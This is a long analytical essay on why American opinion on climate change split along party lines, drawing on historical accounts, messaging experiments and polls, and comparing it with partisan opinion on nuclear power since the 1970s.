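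By 1997 both parties in Congress were wary of a costly treaty. The Senate voted unanimously for a resolution, sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, against any agreement that restricted developed countries but not developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol did exactly that, and Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans in the electorate were moving apart at the time. The parties' leaders were divided in how they talked about warming, even though their senators had just voted the same way on the treaty's central term.

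The gap kept growing after 2001, when George W. Bush rejected Kyoto and the Global Climate Coalition disbanded. A few leading Republicans still wanted action. Senator John McCain co-sponsored a bill to create a national cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced one in California.

### What the critics of this account get right

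A detailed reply appeared on the forum LessWrong in the form of a conference referee's report. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* recommends rejecting Heninger's paper, mainly because it blames the environmental movement but gives little evidence about what the movement did. The reviewer found no support for the claim that environmentalists dealt with only one party.

This objection succeeds, because nearly everyone who makes a decision in Heninger's history is a politician. Gore held the hearings, Clinton proposed the tax, and the two of them promoted Kyoto. The movement adopts climate change as a cause and endorses a presidential ticket, but neither step shows that it turned away willing Republicans. One environmental lobbyist who worked in Washington from about 1990 to 2001 remembers the opposite, including close cooperation with the Heritage Foundation and the Cato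 Institute, leading conservative and libertarian think tanks. By 2001 those coalitions were eroding, because working with the other side had begun to endanger a group's fundraising and access. One person's recollection doesn't settle the matter, but Heninger's thesis requires evidence that environmentalists neglected willing Republicans, and this recollection is evidence that they didn't.

The reviewer also asked what the movement should have done instead and what would have happened if it had. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* suggests that environmentalists could have cultivated staff in Republican offices and at conservative think tanks, only one of which regularly promoted climate skepticism as late as 1995. It also suggests that Gore could have made *An Inconvenient Truth* with Schwarzenegger or McCain. These suggestions are plausible, but there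 is little evidence that they would have worked, and McCain's career gives some reason to doubt it. Republicans nominated him for president in 2008 despite his climate bill, but this did not prevent a steep fall in their voters' belief in warming over the two years after he lost.

The review proposes a rival explanation in which neither side made a mistake. Environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, and each was strong enough to win over a major party. The conflict broke out in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed laws that would seriously hurt the companies' profits.

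This explanation fits the dates better than Heninger's. Cheap agreements passed with almost no opposition up to 1992, and the fights began with an energy tax and a binding treaty. The explanation also weakens the comparison with other countries. Of the seven countries without a partisan gap, all except Britain import nearly all their oil, gas and coal, so they had no large domestic industry to organize against climate policy. That may explain their unity as much as their campaigners' tact does.

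But a clash of interests doesn't explain why the companies' allies ended up in one party. According to Heninger, fossil fuel companies favored Republicans only slightly before the 1990s. Oil-producing states leaned Republican, but coal states such as Byrd's elected Democrats. The industry could have kept allies in both parties, as it did in the 1997 Senate vote, and the dispute would then have been regional instead of partisan. Costly proposals probably made a fight unavoidable, but whether it became partisan depended on which leaders championed the proposals and which party saw an advantage in opposing them.

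The reviewer also raises the awkward fact that Gore's hearings in the early 1980s did not polarize anyone. He was then a little-known congressman defending a research budget, but as vice president he was famous and was asking for a treaty. Either his fame or the treaty could explain why the public reacted only later. The urgency of his message explains it less well, since Hansen's warning in 1988 was as urgent as anything Gore said about Kyoto.

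### The organized campaign against climate policy

Heninger considers the choices of fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more blameworthy than those of environmentalists, but focuses on the environmental movement because other activists can imitate or avoid what it did. Researchers who study the opposition have tried to measure how much of the public case against climate science came from organized groups.

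Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman, in *The organisation of denial* (2008), examined 141 English-language books published between 1972 and 2005 that denied the seriousness of environmental problems. More than 92 percent had links to conservative think tanks, through their authors or publishers. They also found that 90 percent of the conservative think tanks that worked on environmental issues promoted such skepticism. Heninger's figure of a single think tank in 1995 seems inconsistent with this, but it covers only climate, and most of these institutes had not yet taken a position on that issue.

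In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), Justin Farrell used software to analyze 40,785 texts that 164 organizations opposed to climate action produced between 1993 and 2013. Organizations with corporate funding were more likely than the rest to write polarizing material, and their choice of topics also differed over time. This correlation can't show whether companies paid groups to write this way or chose groups that already did.

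Most experts now accept that the campaign mattered. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* quotes the United Nations climate panel's 2022 finding that "vested economic and political interests have organized and financed misinformation" in the United States. Still, counts of books and texts show who supplied the arguments but not how many voters they persuaded. Few Americans read think tank reports, so the arguments reached them mainly through politicians and the news media. After 1994 the Republican House invited roughly as many skeptics as mainstream climate scientists to its hearings, and Heninger writes that the press began to treat the science as an open debate. But the coverage Krosnick and colleagues counted in late 1997 mostly affirmed warming, so the skeptics' access to the press probably explains little of the Republican shift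 that autumn.

The campaign also explains the start of the split better than its later growth. The gap kept widening after the Global Climate Coalition closed, and after the mainstream media stopped giving skeptics equal time in 2003 and 2004. Some companies continued to fund skeptics, but by then Republican politicians and voters had their own reasons to take the skeptics' side.

Conservatives' distrust of science looks more like a reaction to the regulation that follows from some research than a dislike of scientists, so a general loss of faith in science doesn't seem to make the campaign unnecessary as an explanation. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity* does describe a study of surveys from 1974 to 2010 in which Republicans began with the highest trust in science of any group and finished with the lowest. But the same review reports work by McCright and colleagues showing that conservatives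 trust "production science", which helps industry make things, more than liberals do. They distrust "impact science", which studies the harm that industry causes and produces the findings that lead to regulation.

### Experiments on solution aversion

Solution aversion would give such a campaign a receptive audience. In Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, Republicans were far more willing to accept the scientists' forecast when the remedy relied on the free market. IFLScience reports similar results for the health effects of pollution, and notes that about two thirds of the Republicans did not shift. Taken at face value, the finding still leaves much Republican skepticism unexplained, since nearly half of Republicans rejected the forecast even when the remedy was one they should have liked.

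Related experiments show that the wording of a policy affects how many Republicans support it. Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, review a study in which the same charge was called either a "carbon tax" or a "carbon offset". Calling it an offset eliminated the partisan gap in support. Presenting a policy as a way to reduce air pollution or secure energy supplies, with no mention of the climate, can also increase Republican support. These results confirm the aversion to taxes, but they concern support for a policy, while solution aversion is the stronger claim that disliking a policy changes what people believe about the facts.

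Surveys alone can't establish which side caused the split. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change predicted support for a carbon tax or cap-and-trade much better among Republicans than among Democrats. They note that the cause could run in either direction. Skeptics may see no need for the policy, or people who oppose the policy may persuade themselves to doubt climate change.

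Later and larger experiments suggest that the original effect was overestimated. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested 4,000 American adults for the broader tendency behind solution aversion, believing what suits one's motives. Contrary to their hypotheses, they found no evidence that it explained climate denial. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, and the effects differed little between the parties. If Republicans' beliefs depended heavily on the remedy, messages designed around their preferences should have moved them much more than they moved Democrats.

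The Green New Deal shows how the aversion might work outside an experiment. This package of climate policies was very far from a free-market remedy, yet conservatives at first supported it along with liberals, according to research that Rode and Ditto describe. Over time, liberals became keener and conservatives turned against it, especially those who followed conservative media, although the policy had not changed. Conservatives seem to have turned against it only after others told them what it would cost and whose idea it was, which suggests that dislike of a remedy depends partly on party cues and organized opposition. The divide among Republicans is consistent with this. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* reports that in October 2013, 61 percent of Republicans outside the Tea Party, a movement against taxes and federal spending, saw solid evidence of warming, compared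 with 25 percent of those inside it.

### Did partisanship help the movement?

Heninger looked for some benefit from the split and didn't find it, even though a partisan fight attracts reporters and a committed party can pass laws. Overall support for environmental spending fell after 1990. Gallup's measures of opinion on global warming were roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. Mentions of acid rain, deforestation and endangered species in books peaked in the early 1990s and then fell, but mentions of "climate change" leveled off and then began growing again in the mid-2000s.

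These figures are evidence against the idea that a cause needs partisanship to become popular. They are weaker evidence that partisanship made this cause unpopular, because support for government spending of every kind fell in the early 1990s, and more Americans now expect warming to threaten their own way of life than did in 1997.

Heninger counted the major environmental laws and amendments Congress has passed since 1945, using official lists supplemented by Wikipedia, and found many more in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s than in any later decade. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States signed four more between 1989 and 2001, but the Senate never ratified them. Some of the decline in lawmaking would have happened anyway, because Congress needs to create a framework for clean air or clean water only once, and the easier problems came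 first. The change in treaty ratification is harder to explain this way, although the later treaties may also have demanded more.

Partisanship has also made policy less stable. Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol and George W. Bush rejected it. Barack Obama negotiated the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump withdrew from it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again in 2025. One party can pass a very large climate law alone, as Democrats did in 2022 with the Inflation Reduction Act, which received no Republican votes in Congress. But three years later Republicans cut back many of its clean energy tax credits without any Democratic votes.

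## Experiments with frightening climate messages

In the climate debate, alarm came with partisan messengers and costly proposals, and experiments can separate its effect from theirs. Few studies change only the tone of a message, but several come close enough to help test whether alarm alone polarizes Republicans and Democrats.

### Do dire messages make people doubt the problem?

The most influential evidence that alarm backfires comes from *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They started from the idea that many people need to see the world as just, orderly and stable. News of a coming catastrophe threatens that belief, and people can protect it by denying that the catastrophe is real.

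The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first of two experiments by Feinberg and Willer. They asked 97 Berkeley undergraduates about their politics, their skepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. The students then read one of two versions of a text about warming. One ended in doom, and the other ended with technologies that could reduce carbon emissions. Students who read the doom version became more skeptical, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Strong believers in a just world who read the hopeful version became less skeptical.

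The second experiment had only 45 participants. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". The first group, which the exercise had nudged toward believing in a just world, was more skeptical about climate change afterward.

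Only one of the two articles in the first experiment offered a solution, so they differed in more than tone. The samples were also very small, with about 48 people reading each version. A study of that size can reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. The effects of climate messages are much smaller. In *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) combined 76 American experiments, with 76,033 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to the 53rd. An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to reliably detect an effect of that size.

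Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. With two colleagues, they called their original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people, according to Willer and colleagues. Both men also worked on the 2026 megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, which began with five replications, totaling 3,216 participants, of three highly cited climate messaging strategies. These replications found limited evidence that the strategies persuade people, which is a reason to be wary of well-known results in this field.

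Even if the just-world effect is real, it may not divide the parties much. Suppose 60 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats believe strongly in a just world, and a dire message lowers belief in warming by 10 points, but only among those people. Belief would fall by 6 points among Republicans and 4 points among Democrats, so the gap would grow by only 2 points.

### Fear usually persuades people a little

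A fear appeal tries to change what people think or do by stressing the harm they face if they don't. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals for decades, mostly about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired. PsyPost's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* adds that fear appeals worked better when they described how to avoid the threat, and when they asked people to do something once instead of repeatedly.

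An earlier review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), puts even more weight on efficacy, people's confidence that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out. Strong fear changed behavior most when the message also gave people that confidence. Without it, strong fear produced the most defensiveness, such as avoiding the subject or resisting the message. A simpler explanation of the first Berkeley experiment, then, is that students may have resisted the doom version because it gave them nothing to do, regardless of their beliefs about justice.

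Researchers still disagree about how far to trust fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that some think they work only in very rare cases, and that American public health bodies are also divided. Much less evidence exists about behavior than about opinions. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference.

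Climate change is also a harder subject for a fear appeal than most health risks. A person can largely avoid tetanus by getting a vaccine, but nobody can avoid climate change by acting alone. The remedies are mostly laws, and one party dislikes many of them. Yet *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* reports an experiment in which appeals for individual action produced more reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to limit one's freedom, than appeals for policy did. The experiment also varied the level of threat. The more threatening messages made people more afraid, but there was no significant evidence that the level of threat changed the difference between the two kinds of appeal.

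Rode and colleagues combined American experiments on climate messages, but too few of the experiments tested emotion to separate the effects of fear and hope. The messages' effects did not differ significantly by party, so Republicans were not unusually hard to persuade. Support for policies was harder to change than belief in warming. Messages designed to create doubt had larger effects than messages designed to increase belief, which suggests that opponents of climate policy had the easier task.

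### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested an alarmist message on a far larger scale in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries, including about 7,900 Americans, and randomly assigned them to one of 11 climate interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

In one intervention, participants read a "doom and gloom" text with pictures. It stated that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about melting glaciers and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Participants rated their emotions before and after reading it. The researchers then measured four outcomes, and the text affected each differently.

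The text hardly changed belief in climate change, which the researchers measured by asking people how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, with statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency". The text also had no clear average effect on support for nine policies, including carbon taxes and public transportation, but support fell among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate.

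The text was most effective at getting people to share information. Participants said whether they would post a tip about cutting food-related emissions by eating less meat and dairy. Those who had read the doom text were 12.1 percent more willing to do so than the control group, the largest increase from any intervention. Even climate skeptics became more willing to share.

Finally, participants could plant up to eight real trees by completing pages of a tedious number-spotting task. People who had read the doom text completed fewer pages. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the text may have made individual effort seem futile. But the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience.

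Because the control group read Dickens, these results show the effect of the whole text, including its facts, and not of its tone alone. Comparing the text with the other interventions helps a little in separating the two. One warned of "super hurricanes, gigantic wildfires" and extreme shortages of food and water, then asked participants to write themselves a letter from the year 2030 about what they wished they had done. Another described recent disasters in the participant's own country, which for Americans included Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, and asked how climate change would affect their community. This second intervention raised belief by 2.3 points, more than any other.

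Both messages were frightening, and neither reduced belief in climate change or support for climate policy. The letter from the future increased policy support among both liberals and conservatives. The doom text may therefore have failed because it gave readers nothing to do about the threat, as Witte and Allen's review would predict. But the interventions also differed in other ways, and writing about one's own life may persuade people regardless of how frightening the subject is.

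### A message can alarm both parties and still divide them

The average effect of a message doesn't show whether it polarizes people. In the hypothetical example below, equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans read either a calm warning or one of three frightening versions.

| Version | Democrats concerned (%) | Republicans concerned (%) | Everyone concerned (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
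| Calm | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Frightening, alarms Democrats more | 82 | 34 | 58 | 48 |
| Frightening, alarms Republicans more | 74 | 42 | 58 | 32 |
| Frightening, repels Republicans | 76 | 24 | 50 | 52 |

The version that alarms Democrats more and the version that alarms Republicans more both raise average concern by 8 points, but the first widens the partisan gap by 8 points and the second narrows it by 8. The version that repels Republicans widens the gap by 12 points but leaves average concern unchanged, so anyone looking only at the average would wrongly conclude that tone made no difference.

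A warning can widen the partisan gap and still help the person giving it. A campaigner who needs Republican votes would do better with the alarming version than the calm one, because it leaves 34 percent of Republicans concerned instead of 30, even though it raises concern more among Democrats. But the wider gap may cause trouble later if politicians notice it and start treating the issue as belonging to one party.

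Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, looked for such differences in the global trial's data. They split 51,224 participants from 60 countries into a more liberal half and a more conservative half within each country. In the control group, liberals scored 80.7 on belief and conservatives 74.2. On policy support, the scores were 70.5 and 67.1.

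The doom text did not significantly change belief among liberals or conservatives, or the gap between them. It reduced policy support among conservatives but had no significant effect on support among liberals. This widened the gap in policy support by 1.74 points, from about 3.4 to about 5.1. No other intervention significantly changed that gap.

That is the best evidence from a large trial that an alarmist message can polarize people by itself, but it is weak. The margin of error runs from 0.15 to 3.33 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Even if none of the 11 interventions affected the gap, there would be roughly a 43 percent chance of at least one significant result. The trial's "conservatives" were the more conservative half of each country's sample, a very different group from the Republican Party.

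The doom text also reduced conservatives' tree planting, but so did seven other interventions, including a patriotic appeal to protect the nation's way of life. The reduction is therefore weak evidence about the effect of alarm in particular.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* comes closer to isolating the effect of alarm. Some of its 10,527 participants read that scientists agree human-caused climate change is real. Others read an updated message, which added that scientists agree it is a crisis. The addition made the message neither more nor less effective. Both messages worked better on people with right-leaning views, who had underestimated the consensus more to begin with, so if anything the messages would narrow the gap between left and right. But calling climate change a crisis is much milder than describing its frightening effects at length,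 and the result may not extend to stronger language.

Recent American trials also find few differences in how the parties respond, although most of the messages tested were not especially frightening. In the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats responded significantly differently in only 12 of 90 tests, and chance alone would produce four or five. The largest increase in belief was 3.12 points, about 14 percent of the gap between the parties, so the gap was roughly 22 points. If a message moved Democrats that much and left Republicans unchanged, the gap would grow to only about 25 points.

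*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) compared many strategies for getting people to act. In *Reply to Loh and Ren* (2025), a response to critics of that trial, Sinclair and colleagues report that no strategy significantly backfired at any level of political ideology, and that intentions to act rose slightly more among conservatives than among liberals. But few participants strongly disbelieved in climate change, so the trial provides little evidence about the people most likely to react against a warning.

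*A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of "The 2024 State of the Climate Report"* (2025) tested different ways of presenting a scientific report subtitled "Perilous Times on Planet Earth". Hardly any of them changed people's attitudes or intentions, but a journalistic version that stressed what readers could do produced modest improvements among Democrats. The small partisan difference in this study came from making the message more encouraging.

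### Why one neutral message differs from years of campaigning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single messages. Climate Advocacy Lab, in its advice to campaigners, notes that all 76 experiments in the meta-analysis by Rode and colleagues tested a single exposure. The global trial doesn't show whether the 1.74-point widening, if real, lasts or accumulates. A hundred such messages might have no lasting effect on the gap if the widening fades within a week, but they would widen it by about 17 points if even a tenth of each message's effect lasted and accumulated.

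Participants had also heard about climate change for years before these trials. In the 27-country test, the messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them. A frightening message might therefore have had a larger effect in 1988, when most Americans were hearing about global warming for the first time. But polls from around then show no sign that it would have divided the parties.

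Long campaigns by known partisans may turn frightening language into a party cue, even when the source is neutral. The doom text in the global trial cited the United Nations climate panel and had no connection to an American politician. But someone who has spent years hearing Al Gore and other Democrats describe a climate catastrophe may come to recognize that kind of language as Democratic. If conservatives reacted against the doom text, it could be because fear itself repels them or because they associated its language with Democrats. An experiment on climate change in the 2020s can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

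The increase in sharing suggests another way alarm could divide people over time. If frightening messages make people more willing to pass on climate information, more of it will reach others through friends, activists and politicians whose loyalties they know. A warning from a neutral source could then reach people as a message from one party's supporters.

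## Nuclear power since the protests of the 1970s

Americans heard frightening warnings about nuclear power for well over a decade, whereas experiments on climate messages last minutes. Many of the warnings came from people on the left, and two major accidents seemed to confirm them. If years of alarm from one side were enough to divide opinion about a risk along party lines, nuclear power should be among the country's most partisan issues.

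### The antinuclear movement

Surveys before the late 1970s found 70 to 80 percent support for nuclear power, according to *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review by the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute. The early critics included a small minority of experts, many of them biologists and other life scientists. Some physical scientists joined them after breaking with the government over nuclear weapons testing. Activists sought out these dissenters and publicized their doubts. According to the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose history the review follows, news coverage then grew and became more negative, Congress and the courts took up the issue, and public opinion turned against nuclear power last.

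Leading critics objected to the people who ran the industry as well as to radiation. The writer Jerry Mander argued in 1978 that anyone who accepts nuclear power plants must "also accept a technoscientific-industrial-military elite". At an antinuclear rally in 1979, the biologist Barry Commoner asked, "Who owns the air? Who owns the water?" before attacking electric utilities and oil companies. Such contemptuous language about a whole class of people comes close to what Kahan calls antagonistic memes.

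The first big electoral test was Proposition 15, a 1976 ballot measure in California that would have regulated nuclear plants more strictly and made their operators insure fully against accidents. *Special Report*, a press article from the campaign, notes that federal law limited the industry's liability to $560 million, although the government's Atomic Energy Commission had estimated that one accident could cost $17 billion. The article also pairs the measure with the activist Tom Hayden's campaign for the Democratic Senate nomination. Hayden's wife, the actress Jane Fonda, later starred in *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reactor accident. Some of the campaign material was less dramatic. *Nuclear Power: Who Needs It?* (Brown, FitzGerald and colleagues, 1976), a pamphlet by left-wing scientists, began by questioning forecasts of energy demand.

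Californians rejected Proposition 15 by two to one. By then, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), similar measures were on the ballot in Oregon and Colorado, and campaigners were promoting others in about 20 more states.

Studies of the California vote disagree about how political it was. *Is nuclear power just another environmental issue* found that party and ideology were much more closely related to voters' views on nuclear power than to their views on the environment in general. *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative*, based on a survey in Sacramento County, also linked conservatism with opposition to the measure. But *Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979) found no evidence that opposition to nuclear power belonged to a wider ideology. In its panel of more than 1,000 Californians, the belief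 most closely related to a person's view was that radioactive waste would harm future generations.

Both findings could be right if views on nuclear power were only weakly related to party. Republican and Democratic voters differed little on the environment in the 1970s, so even a "much larger" difference on nuclear power may have been modest. The study that found the larger difference also looked only at people who voted in a primary. They probably follow politics more closely than other people, so in Zaller's model they would be among the first to divide.

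### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the following ten months. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points in Harris polls. Their lead fell to 1 point, recovered to 19 by August, and disappeared for a time in the autumn, when a commission of inquiry published its report. By January 1980 the lead was 12 points.

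The accident changed some opinions surprisingly little. A week afterward, 30 percent of Americans called nuclear plants "not so safe", only 2 points more than in October 1978. Opposition to having a plant in one's own community, already at 56 percent that October, also hardly changed. Many people could fit the accident to what they already believed. Supporters could point out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

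The most lasting division researchers noticed was between men and women. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981), a review of about 230 surveys, found that women turned against nuclear power much more sharply than men. Two years later, men's support had almost recovered but women's had not. The public as a whole still favored building more plants by 5 to 10 points. In 1980, voters in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota rejected severe restrictions on nuclear power, although voters in Oregon approved some.

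Researchers disagree about how the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 affected public opinion. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) describes a public that was ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa says that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Gallup found that the share of Americans willing to have a nuclear plant within five miles fell from 42 percent in 1976 to 23 percent in 1986. Both accidents happened in that period, but the Harris polls suggest that some of the decline came before either one.

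Energy prices seem to have mattered about as much as accidents. *Nuclear Cognition* describes Gupta and colleagues' analysis of nearly half a century of polls, in which worries about energy supply explained about as much of the variation in support for nuclear power as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan combined. Gallup found that 57 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy a few days before Fukushima, and found similar support a year later. Support fell to 44 percent in 2016. Riffkin, in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, attributes this drop to cheap gasoline, since there had been no major accident for five years.

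### Support by party

The national polls don't establish how large the partisan gap was during the protests. Rankin and colleagues compared supporters and opponents by sex, education, income, occupation, age and region, but not by party. *Nuclear reactions*, a 1985 review, concluded that most demographic factors apart from gender had only a modest influence.

Party leaders don't seem to have divided either. Harris surveyed the public and various groups of leaders in 1975. According to *Survey II of public and leadership attitudes toward nuclear power development*, the public favored building plants, and among the leaders only the environmentalists disagreed. Cohen and Lichter later found, in *Nuclear Power: The Decision Makers Speak*, that about four in five members of Congress supported nuclear power. Democrats controlled the House at the time, so if the sample was representative, most Democrats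 in Congress must have supported it too.

Gallup has asked whether people favor using nuclear energy to provide electricity since 1994, and Republicans have typically been more supportive. The table shows the figures for several years. Those for 2022 come from Gallup's *Americans Divided on Nuclear Energy*, those for 2023 from EnergyTech, and those for 2025 from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

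| March of | Republicans in favor (%) | Democrats in favor (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| 2015 | 68 | 42 | 26 |
| 2016 | 53 | 34 | 19 |
| 2019 | 65 | 42 | 23 |
| 2022 | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| 2023 | 62 | 46 | 16 |
| 2025 | 74 | 46 | 28 |

A poll of this kind includes only about 300 members of each party, so the margin of error on each gap is at least 8 points, and most of the year-to-year movement could be chance. Support in the two parties usually rose and fell together, as it would if both were responding to energy prices. Over the same years, the partisan gap on climate change grew steadily.

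Polls about building a plant nearby show no long-term widening of the partisan gap either. In Gallup (2005), 46 percent of Republicans and 27 percent of Democrats were in favor, a gap of 19 points. The gap was 6 points a year later (Carroll 2006, *Majority of Americans Support Use of Nuclear Energy*) and 19 points again in 2026.

If the partisan gap was small during the protests, it could have grown later without anyone changing their mind about reactors. Suppose 70 percent of conservatives and 40 percent of liberals support nuclear power. If conservatives make up 60 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats, and liberals make up the rest, then 58 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats support it, a gap of 6 points. If conservatives later make up 90 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats, the gap grows to 24 points. The American parties sorted by ideology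 in the decades after the protests, so a modest division between left and right in 1976 could have become a partisan gap of about 20 points by 2009. This is a guess, but it fits the California studies and the later polls.

### Democrats and the nuclear revival

Democratic leaders have become more supportive of nuclear power, largely because it produces electricity without carbon emissions. Barack Obama offered loan guarantees for two new reactors in 2010, and Joe Biden promoted nuclear power as president. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, has talked with Donald Trump about building more nuclear plants. The issue still divides Democrats, however, according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025).

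Democratic voters have become more favorable too, but whether the partisan gap has narrowed depends on the survey question. The next table combines the Gallup figures above with three other series, from Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) and *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). The 2015 figures for the last question are from Riffkin's *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy at 51%*.

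| Question | Earlier: Republicans, Democrats (%) | Latest: Republicans, Democrats (%) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor more nuclear plants (Pew) | 53, 37 (2020) | 69, 52 (2025) | 16 to 17 |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew) | 42, 32 (2022) | 54, 38 (2026) | 10 to 16 |
| Favor using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 60, 39 (2022) | 74, 46 (2025) | 21 to 28 |
| Country should put more emphasis on it (Gallup) | 47, 24 (2015) | 52, 42 (2026) | 23 to 10 |

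Support rose in both parties on all four questions. The gap between the parties narrowed clearly on only one, and that comparison covers a longer period than the others. Opinions about nuclear power are also unusually sensitive to question wording. After Three Mile Island, pollsters could shift opposition to new plants 40 points by changing how much assurance about safety they included in the question.

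If cues from Democratic leaders were driving the revival, support should have risen more among Democrats than among Republicans. In *May 2021 National Public Opinion Survey*, Bisconti (2021), a pollster with links to the nuclear industry, reports that most of the increases after Obama's and Biden's endorsements came from Democrats, and that Biden and Trump voters were about equally supportive. But Gallup's figures don't fit this account well. Democratic support reached its record high of 54 percent in March 2009, almost a year before Obama announced the loan guarantees. The partisan gap in 2022, a year into Biden's presidency, was close to its average for the previous two decades.

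There is no clear sign of an out-party cue either. Republican support hardly changed while Biden was promoting nuclear power, then rose 12 points between 2023 and 2025. Trump's return to office may have helped, but Gallup and Pew both finished their 2025 polls before he signed his May orders to expand nuclear power. Something that affected both parties, such as higher electricity prices or growing demand from data centers, would better explain why support for more plants rose almost equally among Republicans and Democrats.

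### What predicts a person's view

Americans divide over nuclear power by gender as well as by party. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74 percent of men and 44 percent of women favored more plants, a gap of 30 points, compared with 17 between the parties. The gender gap appears within both parties, and Pew found it in 18 of the 20 places it surveyed around the world in 2019 and 2020. In Gallup's 2019 poll, however, the gender gap on using nuclear energy was 17 points, smaller than the partisan gap of 23. In the same poll, college graduates were 23 points more supportive than people with no college education.

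Kahan found that cultural values accounted for almost all the differences between men and women, and between racial groups, in how they judged nuclear power and other environmental risks. But even among people with equally strong hierarchical values, men worried less than women, so values can't fully explain the gender gap.

In *Values predict attitudes toward nuclear power* (2009), Whitfield, Rosa, Dan and Dietz found that support was highest among people who trusted the nuclear industry and its regulators, and that traditional values also predicted support. Fear explains only part of people's attitudes, since a meta-analysis described in *Nuclear Cognition* found that their views of the benefits and costs predicted acceptance better than their views of the risks did.

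Social scientists began studying the politics of experts and activists in the 1980s. Cohen and Lichter found that 95 percent of outside experts supported nuclear power, while none of the activists they surveyed did. However, they surveyed only 12 activists, and antinuclear activists would be expected to oppose it. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that for some elite groups, concern about the risks of new technology was partly a surrogate for ideological criticism of American society.

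Commoner's and Mander's speeches and writings fit this argument. But a correlation between people's politics and their fear of reactors doesn't show that the fear is a substitute for something else. Trusting or distrusting large companies gives a person a reason to believe or doubt their safety claims. Most of the public probably thought about the subject far less than either side did. *Nuclear Cognition* describes a 2012 national survey in which people chose "unsure" more than twice as often as any other answer.

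### The French comparison

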